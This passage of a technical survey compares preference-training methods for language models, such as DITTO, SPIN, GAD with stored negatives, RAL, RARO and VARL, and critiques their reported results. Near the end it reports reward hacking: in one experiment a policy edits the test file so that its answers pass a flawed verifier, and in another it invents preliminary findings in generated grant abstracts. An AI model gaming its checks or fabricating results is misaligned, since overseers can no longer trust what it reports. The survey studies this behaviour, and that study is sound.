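The last row is included because the other pairs make every answer except the demonstrations less likely. With so few demonstrations, this could make the model memorise them. Ranking later answers above earlier ones gives the model texts other than the demonstrations to move towards.

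Shaikh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral chat model separately for each of 20 writers, using seven texts per writer. Half the writers had written emails and blog posts, and the other half news articles. GPT-4 saw a real text by the writer and two generated ones, and chose the generated text that was closer in style. DITTO won 77.1% of its comparisons with other methods on average. Supervised fine-tuning won 65.3% and SPIN 56.8%, although SPIN was designed for thousands of demonstrations. In a separate study, 16 people each wrote four emails as demonstrations and judged new emails without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 68.8% of these comparisons and supervised fine-tuning won 55.5%.

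Shaikh and colleagues also changed one part of DITTO at a time for the writers of emails and blog posts.

| Version of DITTO | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 70.1% |
| No pairs of two model answers | 68.1% |
| No pairs of demonstrations and earlier answers | 63.6% |
| All negatives sampled at the start | 57.3% |
| Reference model updated during training | 45.8% |

Removing the stored negatives lowered DITTO's win rate by 6.5 points, and sampling every negative at the start lowered it by 12.8, so both new and old negatives seem to help. In the main comparison, the standard error of DITTO's win rate across these ten writers was 2.3 points, so the 6.5-point loss is probably real, but the 2-point loss from removing pairs of two model answers could easily be due to chance.

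In the *SODA* experiments, by contrast, redrawing the negatives made DPO worse. One difference is that *SODA* used many thousands of demonstrations. With only seven, a model may soon learn to reject its first answers and then learn little more from them.

Updating the reference model did the most harm. Each update resets all the implicit rewards to zero, so training pushes the model towards the same seven texts again, even if it has already learned them. Shaikh and colleagues also suspect overfitting.

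### Assuming that later answers are better

Pairs of two model answers are useful only if the model improves from round to round, and Shaikh and colleagues note that nothing guarantees this. In their tests, the win rate fell by 3.4% in the second round, so labels that ranked second-round answers above first-round ones were wrong on average. The win rate then rose to 31.5% above its first-round level in the fourth round, but fell again after more than six rounds.

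A small example shows how much damage this could do. Suppose the demonstrator invents a fact in 1% of answers, the first version of the model in 2% and the second in 4%. If a reward model can detect only invented facts and trains on the first two kinds of pairs in DITTO's proportions, the best reward penalises an invented fact by 1.30. If pairs that rank the second version above the first make up 10% of the batch, the penalty falls to 0.98. They would have to make up more than 56% of the batch before the best reward favoured invented facts.

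A 10% share therefore limits the harm from wrong labels. But the measured benefit is also small, so there is little evidence that these pairs are worth including. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* uses a safer version of the assumption because T-SPIN ranks recent answers only above those of the initial model.

### Mixing opponents in self-play

SPIN's published algorithm takes its negatives from the latest model, but its code draws half of them from the model before that. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues tested whether this matters in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024). They trained Gemma 2B on UltraChat demonstrations for three rounds, with 50,000 pairs in the first round and 100,000 in each later one. They used the same number of pairs whether the negatives came from one model or two, so a larger data set can't explain the difference in scores. The table shows GSM8K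 scores and the average of six standard tests.

| Round | Latest model only, average | Latest model only, GSM8K | Two latest models, average | Two latest models, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.63 | 18.20 | 46.65 | 19.33 |
| 2 | 46.57 | 17.66 | 47.19 | 20.39 |
| 3 | 46.69 | 18.12 | 47.60 | 21.23 |

The average score hardly changed after the first round when negatives came only from the latest model. With negatives from two models, it kept rising and finished 0.9 points higher. More than half of that lead came from GSM8K, while the score on MMLU, which tests broad knowledge, was slightly lower.

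In the first round, both settings follow the same procedure because only the base model exists. Their GSM8K scores still differ by 1.1 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The 3.1-point gap in the third round is larger, but it comes from a single run of each setting.

The theory of SPIN suggests why mixing might help. Let $e_t$ be a small error in the model's log-odds between two answers after round $t$. If half the negatives come from the latest model and half from the one before, a fully optimised round gives approximately

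$$e_{t+1} = e_t - \frac{e_t+e_{t-1}}{2\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the error grows by a factor of about 2.2 per round, compared with 9 when all the negatives come from the latest model. Mixing therefore makes the swings grow more slowly but doesn't stop them.

Alami and colleagues also added a KL penalty that keeps the model close to the original base model. This is equivalent to replacing SPIN's reference model with a blend of the latest model $\pi_t$ and the base model:

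$$\pi_{\text{ref}} \propto \pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{base}}^{1-\alpha}.$$

The reported results use $\alpha = 0.95$, because below 0.8 the model stayed too close to the base model to improve much. On MT-Bench, the penalty helped mainly with humanities and science questions and made little difference in mathematics, coding and information extraction. In a fully optimised round, the penalty would change the growth factor at $\beta = 0.1$ only from 9 to 9.05. Any benefit probably comes from keeping some of the base model's abilities, since the penalty does not damp the swings.

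Finally, they drew negatives equally from all past rounds, as in fictitious play. Without the KL penalty, this improved writing, roleplay and science answers. With the penalty, it slightly improved writing, humanities and science but made reasoning slightly worse. MT-Bench has only ten questions in each category, so these differences may be due to chance. Three rounds are also a weak test of using older negatives, because in the third round the negatives come in equal parts from three earlier models instead of two.

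Li, Zhou and colleagues provide more direct evidence about the effect of the negatives' age. Their self-play method pools negatives from the three latest versions of the model. On GSM8K, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 51.3% to 56.9% in four rounds, while SPIN reached 54.6%. Performance fell slightly when they used more than three versions, which they attribute to weak answers from the earliest ones.

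Using only the latest version of the model hurt the method more than any other change tested. But the method also uses earlier versions as reference models, so the stored negatives may account for only part of the difference.

### Persistent negatives

DITTO and the self-play methods train the policy directly on stored answers. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, researchers at Meta AI instead used stored answers only to train a separate reward model. They started from generative adversarial distillation (GAD), which takes all its negatives from the current policy, and added a buffer of pairs from earlier steps. They kept GPT-5-Chat's answers as the demonstrations. Half the pairs in each reward-model batch are new, and half come from the buffer. The updated reward model then scores only the policy's eight new answers to each prompt, and GRPO updates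 the policy on those scores. After each step, the new pairs replace the oldest ones in the buffer.

The buffer holds 4,096 pairs, or 16 steps' worth, and every stored pair is equally likely to enter a batch. Until the buffer has enough pairs, new ones fill the remaining places in the batch.

Stored pairs replace new ones, so the reward model takes the same number of updates on the same number of pairs as in GAD. GAD trains it on every pair once. With the buffer, it still trains on each pair once on average, with half of that use coming when the pair is new and half later. The buffer therefore changes only the timing of each pair's use and which pairs share a batch. A batch probably also covers more prompts, since many of its pairs no longer come from the same groups of eight answers. This could make updates less noisy even if the age of the negatives didn't matter.

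### When stored negatives make the reward more accurate

The Meta researchers describe the effect of the buffer as a trade-off between bias and variance. They take the target to be the ideal reward for the current policy's negatives. The variance $V$ measures how much the learned reward differs between training runs because of random sampling. The bias $B$ is the average error that the old negatives introduce. The mean squared errors are

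$$\text{MSE}_{\text{fresh}} = V_{\text{fresh}}, \qquad \text{MSE}_{\text{mixed}} = V_{\text{mixed}} + B^2.$$

Mixing makes the reward more accurate when the squared bias, $B^2$, is smaller than the drop in variance. Suppose the buffer lowers the variance from 1.0 to 0.7. With a bias of 0.4, mixing reduces the total error from 1.0 to 0.86, but with a bias of 0.6 it raises the error to 1.06.

The result gives a condition for the buffer to help, but the researchers didn't measure either quantity, so they have no evidence that the condition held. They also assume that training on new negatives alone gives the right reward on average. This is unlikely to be exactly true, because the reward model keeps its weights from earlier steps and so still reflects the older pairs.

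The choice of target is also questionable, because a buffer can improve the ranking while increasing the error measured in this analysis. In the earlier example of good, flat and broken answers, the ideal reward for the later policy scored broken answers highest. Adding base-model negatives put the broken answers back at the bottom, but the researchers' measure counts this correction as a squared bias of about 0.10.

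They also prove that the loss on a mixed batch is at least half the loss on the stored pairs. For example, a reward model can't reach an average loss of 0.1 if its loss on the stored pairs is above 0.2. This limits forgetting, but only for answers that are still in the buffer. In the main run, the buffer covered about 2% of the policy's 748 training steps. If the policy stopped inventing facts 50 steps ago, the buffer would no longer contain examples that train the reward model to penalise invented facts. A buffer this short can smooth out sudden changes, but it does almost nothing to prevent forgetting over longer periods.

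### Results at equal computation

The researchers trained two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model went through a warm-up like GAD's, then two passes of adversarial training. The researchers ran each method three times per model, and paired each GAD run with a run that used the buffer and had the same starting checkpoint, data order and settings.

Three language models scored the answers on four test sets, using the same scale as Chi and colleagues, where 50 means an answer is as good as a reference answer. The table gives the average over the test sets.

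| Policy | Judge | Original chat model | SFT only | GAD, new negatives only | Half stored negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen | Gemma-3-27B | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama | Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama | Gemma-3-27B | 39.8 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

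Stored negatives raised the average by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD. When the two Qwen judges scored the Qwen policy, this gain was larger than GAD's gain over supervised fine-tuning. Scores also rose on the three test sets that came from different sources than the training prompts.

The buffer scored higher in all 24 combinations of policy, judge and test set. The researchers point out that the combinations share prompts and reference answers, so they aren't independent tests. The judges also scored the same answers, so a policy that happened to train well would get higher scores from all of them.

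The evidence that the gains exceed the noise between runs comes mainly from three pairs of runs for each policy. With three pairs, an average gain is significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the three differences. Under the Qwen3.5 judge, the standard deviation would have to be below about 0.5 for Qwen's gain of 1.3 points to be significant, and below about 0.4 for Llama's gain of 1.1. The researchers plot the differences but don't give the standard deviations as numbers, and they inconsistently describe the error bars as both 95% intervals and one standard deviation.

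The results agree across two model families, so a real benefit is likely, but its size is uncertain. The researchers also don't report answer lengths, so some of the gain could come from the judges preferring longer answers.

### Does the buffer prevent cycling?

To study stability, the researchers measured how often the reward model scored a demonstration above a new policy answer, just before each update. They report this for one run of each method.

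| | New negatives only | Half stored negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 89.4% | 90.3% |
| Standard deviation over time | 8.7 points | 6.8 points |
| Lowest accuracy | 41.4% | 46.1% |
| Steps below 50% | 6 | 1 |

A dip below 50% means the reward model briefly scored the policy's answers higher than the demonstrations. Cycling would cause such dips when the policy switches to a style that the reward model has stopped penalising. But any sudden change in the policy could have the same effect, and six dips in 748 steps are few. To show cycling, the researchers would have to find the policy returning to a style it had abandoned, but they report no such test. Each run also has its own policy, so the smoother accuracy may come from steadier changes in the answers instead of a better reward model.

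The story-writing experiment by Damani and colleagues provides clearer evidence of swings. When their reward model read whole stories instead of summaries, the length of the policy's stories rose and fell sharply during training. But they changed only what the reward model read, so the comparison doesn't show whether stored negatives would reduce such swings.

The Meta researchers also checked whether the buffer changed what the reward model had learned. They took 128 new prompts, sampled eight answers to each from the fine-tuned policy, and scored them with both final reward models. The two models' rankings of the eight answers to each prompt had an average correlation of 0.80, so the models agreed on most comparisons but not all.

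This is weak evidence about the buffer, because two reward models trained with the same method but different random seeds might agree no more closely. It also doesn't show which ranking was better. Human ratings of the same answers would help settle that.

### Choosing the size, age and share

The main results for persistent negatives cover only one buffer size and one mixing share. The researchers describe two other ways to sample from the buffer but give no results for either. The first favours recent pairs, weighting a pair that is $a$ steps old by $e^{-0.001a}$. In a 16-step buffer, the oldest pair would have 98% of the weight of a new one, so sampling would be almost uniform.

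The second sampling method samples pairs more often if they had a high loss when they entered the buffer. In its stronger form, a pair with equal scores is 14 times as likely to be in a batch as one where the demonstration scores three points higher. This avoids spending updates on pairs the reward model already gets right. But it would also repeat pairs in which the policy's answer was as good as the demonstration, so it could make false negatives more harmful.

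Very old negatives can distort the learned reward even when every label is correct. Suppose the demonstrator uses numbered lists in 30% of answers and the SFT model uses them in 60%. A fixed share of the negatives comes from the SFT model, and the rest come from the current policy. Without a KL penalty, the reward stops favouring or penalising lists only when 30% of all the negatives contain them, as in the demonstrations. The table shows how often the policy must use lists to reach that 30%.

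| Share of negatives from the SFT model | Policy's use of lists when the reward is neutral |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 22.5% |
| 33% | 15% |
| 50% | 0% |

If half the negatives came from the SFT model, the policy would have to stop using lists altogether to offset an earlier overuse that it has already corrected. Wiliński and colleagues also kept half the weight of their refreshed reward on the original pairs, which may be one reason their policy moved further from the demonstrations while its win rate rose.

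Old negatives also have an advantage, since an early answer is less likely than a recent one to be as good as the demonstration. A 16-step buffer loses most of this advantage, but it avoids the problem with lists because the SFT model's answers soon drop out and the neutral point returns to 30%.

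## Tests on tasks where the true reward is known but withheld

In most of the experiments with stored negatives, language models scored the answers, and they may give higher scores to longer or more polished ones. On some tasks, a short program can check every answer instead, which allows the most direct test of what a reward model has learned. Researchers can withhold the program's results during training, train the policy on a learned reward, and then compare the learned scores with correctness. They can also train a second policy on the true reward to see how much worse the first one performs.

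### Training on reference answers alone

Bou and colleagues call their method reinforced adversarial learning (RAL). Their policies are Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a final answer. The judge, also a Qwen3 model, learns to distinguish reference answers from the current policy's final answers, without access to the reasoning.

The first task was to multiply two four-digit numbers. The second, Countdown-Code, required the policy to combine three or four given numbers to reach a target and write the expression into a small Python file. The third was to read a molecule in SMILES, a notation for writing molecules as lines of text, and give its chemical formula. The table shows average scores on the held-out problems, where 1 is perfect.

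| | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | SMILES-to-formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the policy | 0.6B | 1.7B | 8B |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| Learned reward, judge the size of the policy | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| Learned reward, larger judge | 0.949 (4B) | 0.878 (32B) | 0.816 (32B) |
| True reward | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| True reward times learned reward | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |

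With a large enough judge, the learned reward matched the true reward on the first two tasks, where its small leads are within the margin of error. The Countdown-Code figures probably overstate accuracy a little, because a readable file with a wrong solution earned 0.2. If every failure was of this kind, a score of 0.878 means that about 85% of the solutions were correct.

On the chemistry task, the learned reward was 0.137 ahead. Bou and colleagues suggest that the policy can't learn from a right-or-wrong reward when all eight of its answers to a problem are wrong. If the policy is right 5% of the time, this happens on 66% of problems. The learned reward can still be higher for some wrong answers than for others.

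The last row of the table casts some doubt on this explanation. Multiplying the true reward by the judge's score still gives zero to every wrong answer, and most correct formulas for a molecule are the same string. Since the algorithm rescales rewards within each group of answers, the last two rows should describe nearly identical training, but their scores differ by almost 0.1 on the chemistry task. Training runs may therefore vary a good deal by chance, which may also account for part of the learned reward's lead.

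The true reward was also not completely hidden, because Bou and colleagues regularly tested each policy on the held-out problems and reported its best score. They trained the learned-reward policies for longer, which gave those policies more chances at a high score. A developer without a checker couldn't pick the best version this way, and on Countdown-Code the policies with smaller judges stopped improving or got worse.

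Supervised fine-tuning failed at multiplication because the references contained only the product. The model learned to give the product without any working, which a model with 0.6 billion parameters can't do reliably. The result shows how much the policy gained from reasoning before it answered, but it is weak evidence about the value of negatives. On the chemistry task, where reasoning may matter less, fine-tuning beat every other method.

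### Why a judge can be near chance and still useful

As the policy learned to multiply, the judge's accuracy at recognising references fell towards 50%, but it still tended to score answers with smaller errors higher. The log-density ratio explains how both can be true. The references are always correct, so if the policy is correct with probability $a$, the best judge scores a correct product at $1/(1+a)$ and a wrong one at zero.

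| Policy's accuracy | Best score for a correct answer | Best score for a wrong answer | Best judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0 | 97.5% |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0 | 75% |
| 95% | 0.51 | 0 | 52.5% |

In the last row, the judge can barely distinguish the policy's answers from the references because they are nearly always identical, but it can still reject every wrong answer. In the earlier example of false negatives, by contrast, the demonstrations were correct only 95% of the time, and the reward for correctness disappeared once the policy was equally accurate.

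With perfect references, the ideal reward ranks correct answers above wrong ones whichever model supplies the negatives. Frozen negatives from a 5% accurate policy would give the same ranking as fresh ones from a 95% accurate policy. These tasks therefore test whether a real network can learn the right reward from the current policy's answers, but they can't show that another source of negatives would give the wrong target.

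Real judges also departed in a helpful way from the ideal of giving every wrong product the same score. Bou and colleagues' judges must answer with a single letter and no working, so they probably can't check a product exactly, and a near miss is harder for them to reject than a wild guess. This would give the policy partial credit for near misses. Higher scores were more strongly linked to smaller errors for larger judges, particularly late in training. On Countdown-Code, policies trained with the true reward kept larger average errors than those trained with judges, even though they solved about as many problems.

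However, every prompt except the chemistry one gave the judge a hint about what made an answer correct, so it did not have to work out everything from examples. The Countdown-Code prompt included the rules for a valid solution, and the multiplication prompt described the references as exact products.

### The current policy's answers as a curriculum

Bou and colleagues propose that negatives from the current policy act as a curriculum. At first, the policy's answers might have the wrong number of digits, and the judge can learn to reject them by length. Once the policy gets the length right, length no longer distinguishes its answers from the demonstrations, so the judge has to learn a harder check, such as whether the last digit is correct. A judge trained only on the early answers might never learn that check.

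The results fit this account, since errors kept shrinking and the judge's scores remained informative. But every run on these three tasks drew its negatives from the current policy. We can't tell how much the curriculum contributed without a run on frozen negatives or on the same negatives in a different order.

A rule for skipping updates is also meant to keep the judge from becoming too strong too quickly. After a warm-up period, the judge skips an update whenever a running average of its accuracy on new batches exceeds 90% for multiplication or 75% for the other two tasks. It can skip at most 20 or 50 updates in a row, so it continues to adapt to the policy. In the table above, the best judge is right 75% of the time when the policy solves half the problems, so for a weaker policy the rule holds the judge below its best accuracy by design.

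Skipping also changes which negatives the judge learns from. It never trains on the answers in a skipped batch, so it trains on new negatives mainly when it has started to make mistakes. Bou and colleagues don't report a comparison of training with and without the rule.

The effect of the judge's size is hard to isolate. On Countdown-Code, replacing a 1.7-billion-parameter judge with a 32-billion-parameter one raised the score from 0.718 to 0.878 with the same policy and settings. But a judge that trains the policy better also receives better negatives later on, and a more accurate judge skips more updates. The larger judge may therefore have done better because it could learn more from the same answers, because its negatives were more instructive, or both.

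A cleaner test would be to save the policy's answers from one run, train judges of every size on them, and compare the judges' scores with correctness. Training one judge on answers from several stages of the run would separately test the effect of the negatives. In chat, a larger reward model made GAD slightly worse, so the benefit of size may depend on the task or on the skipping rule.

### A critic that can declare a tie

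Cai and colleagues tested RARO with the true reward hidden. In this method, one language model is both the policy and the critic that compares pairs of answers. For the mathematics tasks, they prompted the critic to judge which answer was correct, so here too they supplied the criterion.

On those tasks, the critic earns 1 point for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for declaring a tie and nothing for picking the policy's. A tie therefore has a higher expected reward whenever the critic's best guess has less than a 55% chance of being right. If the two answers are identical, guessing earns 0.5 on average, so declaring a tie is better. The policy earns 0.6 for a tie and 1 if the critic picks its answer as the expert's. This removes much of the harm from false negatives, because a correct answer that matches the expert's gets a steady reward instead of one that depends on a random guess.

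Cai and colleagues tested RARO on a version of Countdown with four numbers and a target of 24, and on DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5 models.

| Task and size of the policy | Supervised fine-tuning | RARO | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
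| DeepMath, 7B | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

RARO came close to the true reward on Countdown but trailed it by 7 to 10 points on DeepMath. DeepMath answers are harder to check, since checking one often means solving the problem again, whereas a Countdown solution takes only a few sums. After about 150 steps, the critic declared a tie in around 70% of its verdicts. If that figure comes from the smallest DeepMath model, which solved only 41% of the test problems, many of those ties probably involved wrong answers.

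The critic could also rank answers from a single policy, a task on which the reward models of Sun and van der Schaar and of Wiliński and colleagues did badly or only slightly better than chance. Cai and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each DeepMath problem from the policy and used the critic to pick a winner by knockout tournament. This raised accuracy from 41.6% to 53.6% for the smallest model and from 57.8% to 68.4% for the largest. Some of this ability may come from the model's general skill at checking mathematics, since the critic works through each problem before choosing an answer.

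They also ran three rounds of DPO, with the expert's answers as positives and new policy answers as negatives in each round. On Countdown, accuracy fell from 40.4% after the first round to 32.5% after the second. DPO cannot treat two answers as tied, so a policy answer counts as worse than the expert's even when it is correct. Refreshing the negatives also made DPO worse in *SODA*.

### What the critic's buffer prevents

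Half of the critic's pairs come from a buffer of all past answers, and the rest come from the current policy. When Cai and colleagues removed the buffer, the smallest DeepMath model's accuracy fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as with supervised fine-tuning. They removed five parts one at a time, and removing the buffer caused the largest drop. Removing the tie verdict, for example, lowered accuracy to 38.6%.

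Without the buffer, the critic's reward swung widely after about 300 steps. Eventually the critic output a tie every time, which left the policy with nothing to learn from. Cai and colleagues say the policy was cycling through a fixed set of tricks that the critic kept forgetting. This is better evidence for a buffer than the gains in chat quality from persistent negatives, because the task has known answers and the failure shows in the training curves.

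This result still comes from one run at one model size. The 5.9-point drop is a little over twice the standard error, which accounts for the choice of test problems but not for variation between runs. Using one network as both policy and critic may also make forgetting worse, since every policy update changes the critic's weights. A separate reward model might need the buffer less.

### Multiplying the learned reward by a verifier

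VARL, a method from Damani and colleagues, uses a learned reward alongside the true one. An answer that fails the verifier gets a reward of zero, and one that passes gets a classifier's estimate of the probability that it is a demonstration. The classifier's negatives are all answers that passed, so its training can focus on how correct answers differ from the demonstrations.

In the program-repair experiment, training with the classifier alone led to small edits but did not improve accuracy. Training with the verifier alone improved accuracy, but the policy rewrote whole programs. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as the verifier alone, and kept edits about as small as human ones.

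Damani and colleagues also used Countdown-Code, with a verifier that the policy could cheat by editing the test file. They could measure cheating by running the original test as well. With the flawed verifier alone, the policy soon stopped solving the arithmetic problems and edited the test instead. It still cheated on over 96% of answers with a KL penalty at either strength they tried. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, with about 1% cheating.

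Cheating appeared briefly around step 30 of a VARL run, and refreshed negatives probably stopped it. Damani and colleagues suggest that the classifier learned to treat cheating as a sign that the policy had written the answer. But 10% of their demonstrations cheated too. If only 1% of the policy's outputs cheated, cheating would be far more common among the demonstrations, so an ideal classifier would score a cheating answer nearly twice as high as an honest one. The policy's cheating rate should then rise back towards 10%. The run lasted only about 120 steps, which may have been too short to show this.

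Damani and colleagues' policy made no meaningful progress on Countdown-Code when trained with the classifier alone, while Bou and colleagues' policy did well on much the same task. The size of the reward model can't be the whole reason, since Damani and colleagues' classifier had 3 billion parameters and Bou and colleagues' smallest judge had 1.7 billion. Bou and colleagues trained for thousands of steps, checked all their references, gave the judge the rules, and showed it only the expression and whether the test file had changed. Damani and colleagues gave the classifier both files in full. Both groups drew their negatives from the current policy, and any of these differences could matter as much as the choice of negatives.

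### When answers leave room for style

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that labelling answers only by who wrote them teaches a reward model to judge style. Short exact answers mostly avoid this problem, because any two correct answers to a multiplication problem are the same string of digits, and a reward model that isn't shown the reasoning has almost nothing else to judge. Success on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that the reward model would work on letters, essays or even programs.

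Bou and colleagues also tested longer answers. They prompted policies to write a plausible research abstract without naming the field, and used 5,000 biomedical abstracts as references. One policy's judge was a 14-billion-parameter model that was updated during training. Another policy's judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, which stayed fixed. It compared each generated abstract with a real one, and its prompt included the fact that the real ones were biomedical.

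Under the fixed judge, the reward kept rising, but 125 of the final 128 abstracts described the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. With the updated judge, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical, but they stayed about as varied as at the start. Refreshed negatives would correct this kind of collapse the same way they lower the reward for overlong answers. However, the fixed judge, Haiku, was also a different model from the updated one, gave only right-or-wrong rewards and had never trained on the references. The comparison shows that a fixed judge can fail badly, but using a frozen copy of the trained judge would have tested refreshing more fairly.

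Bou and colleagues' largest experiment used abstracts of grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, with a 32-billion-parameter policy and a 235-billion-parameter judge. A third of the judge's negatives came from a buffer of the last 500 batches. The judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, while its accuracy on stored ones stayed high. The buffer may have helped the judge keep detecting the kinds of output the policy produced earlier, but early abstracts may also be easier to recognise. They did not train a judge without the buffer, and they also smoothed the judge's weights over time, which could have steadied the reward too.

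Biomedical researchers who saw a real and a generated abstract for the same title mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time, which is close to chance and up from 44% before training. Five language models made the same mistake 35% of the time, up from at most 4% before training.

No program can compute the true quality of a grant abstract, so these figures measure only resemblance to real abstracts. The policy received just a title, and its later abstracts supported their hypotheses with preliminary findings from experiments that nobody had run. Real abstracts often report preliminary findings, and the judge could not check them, so the policy could earn reward by inventing results.
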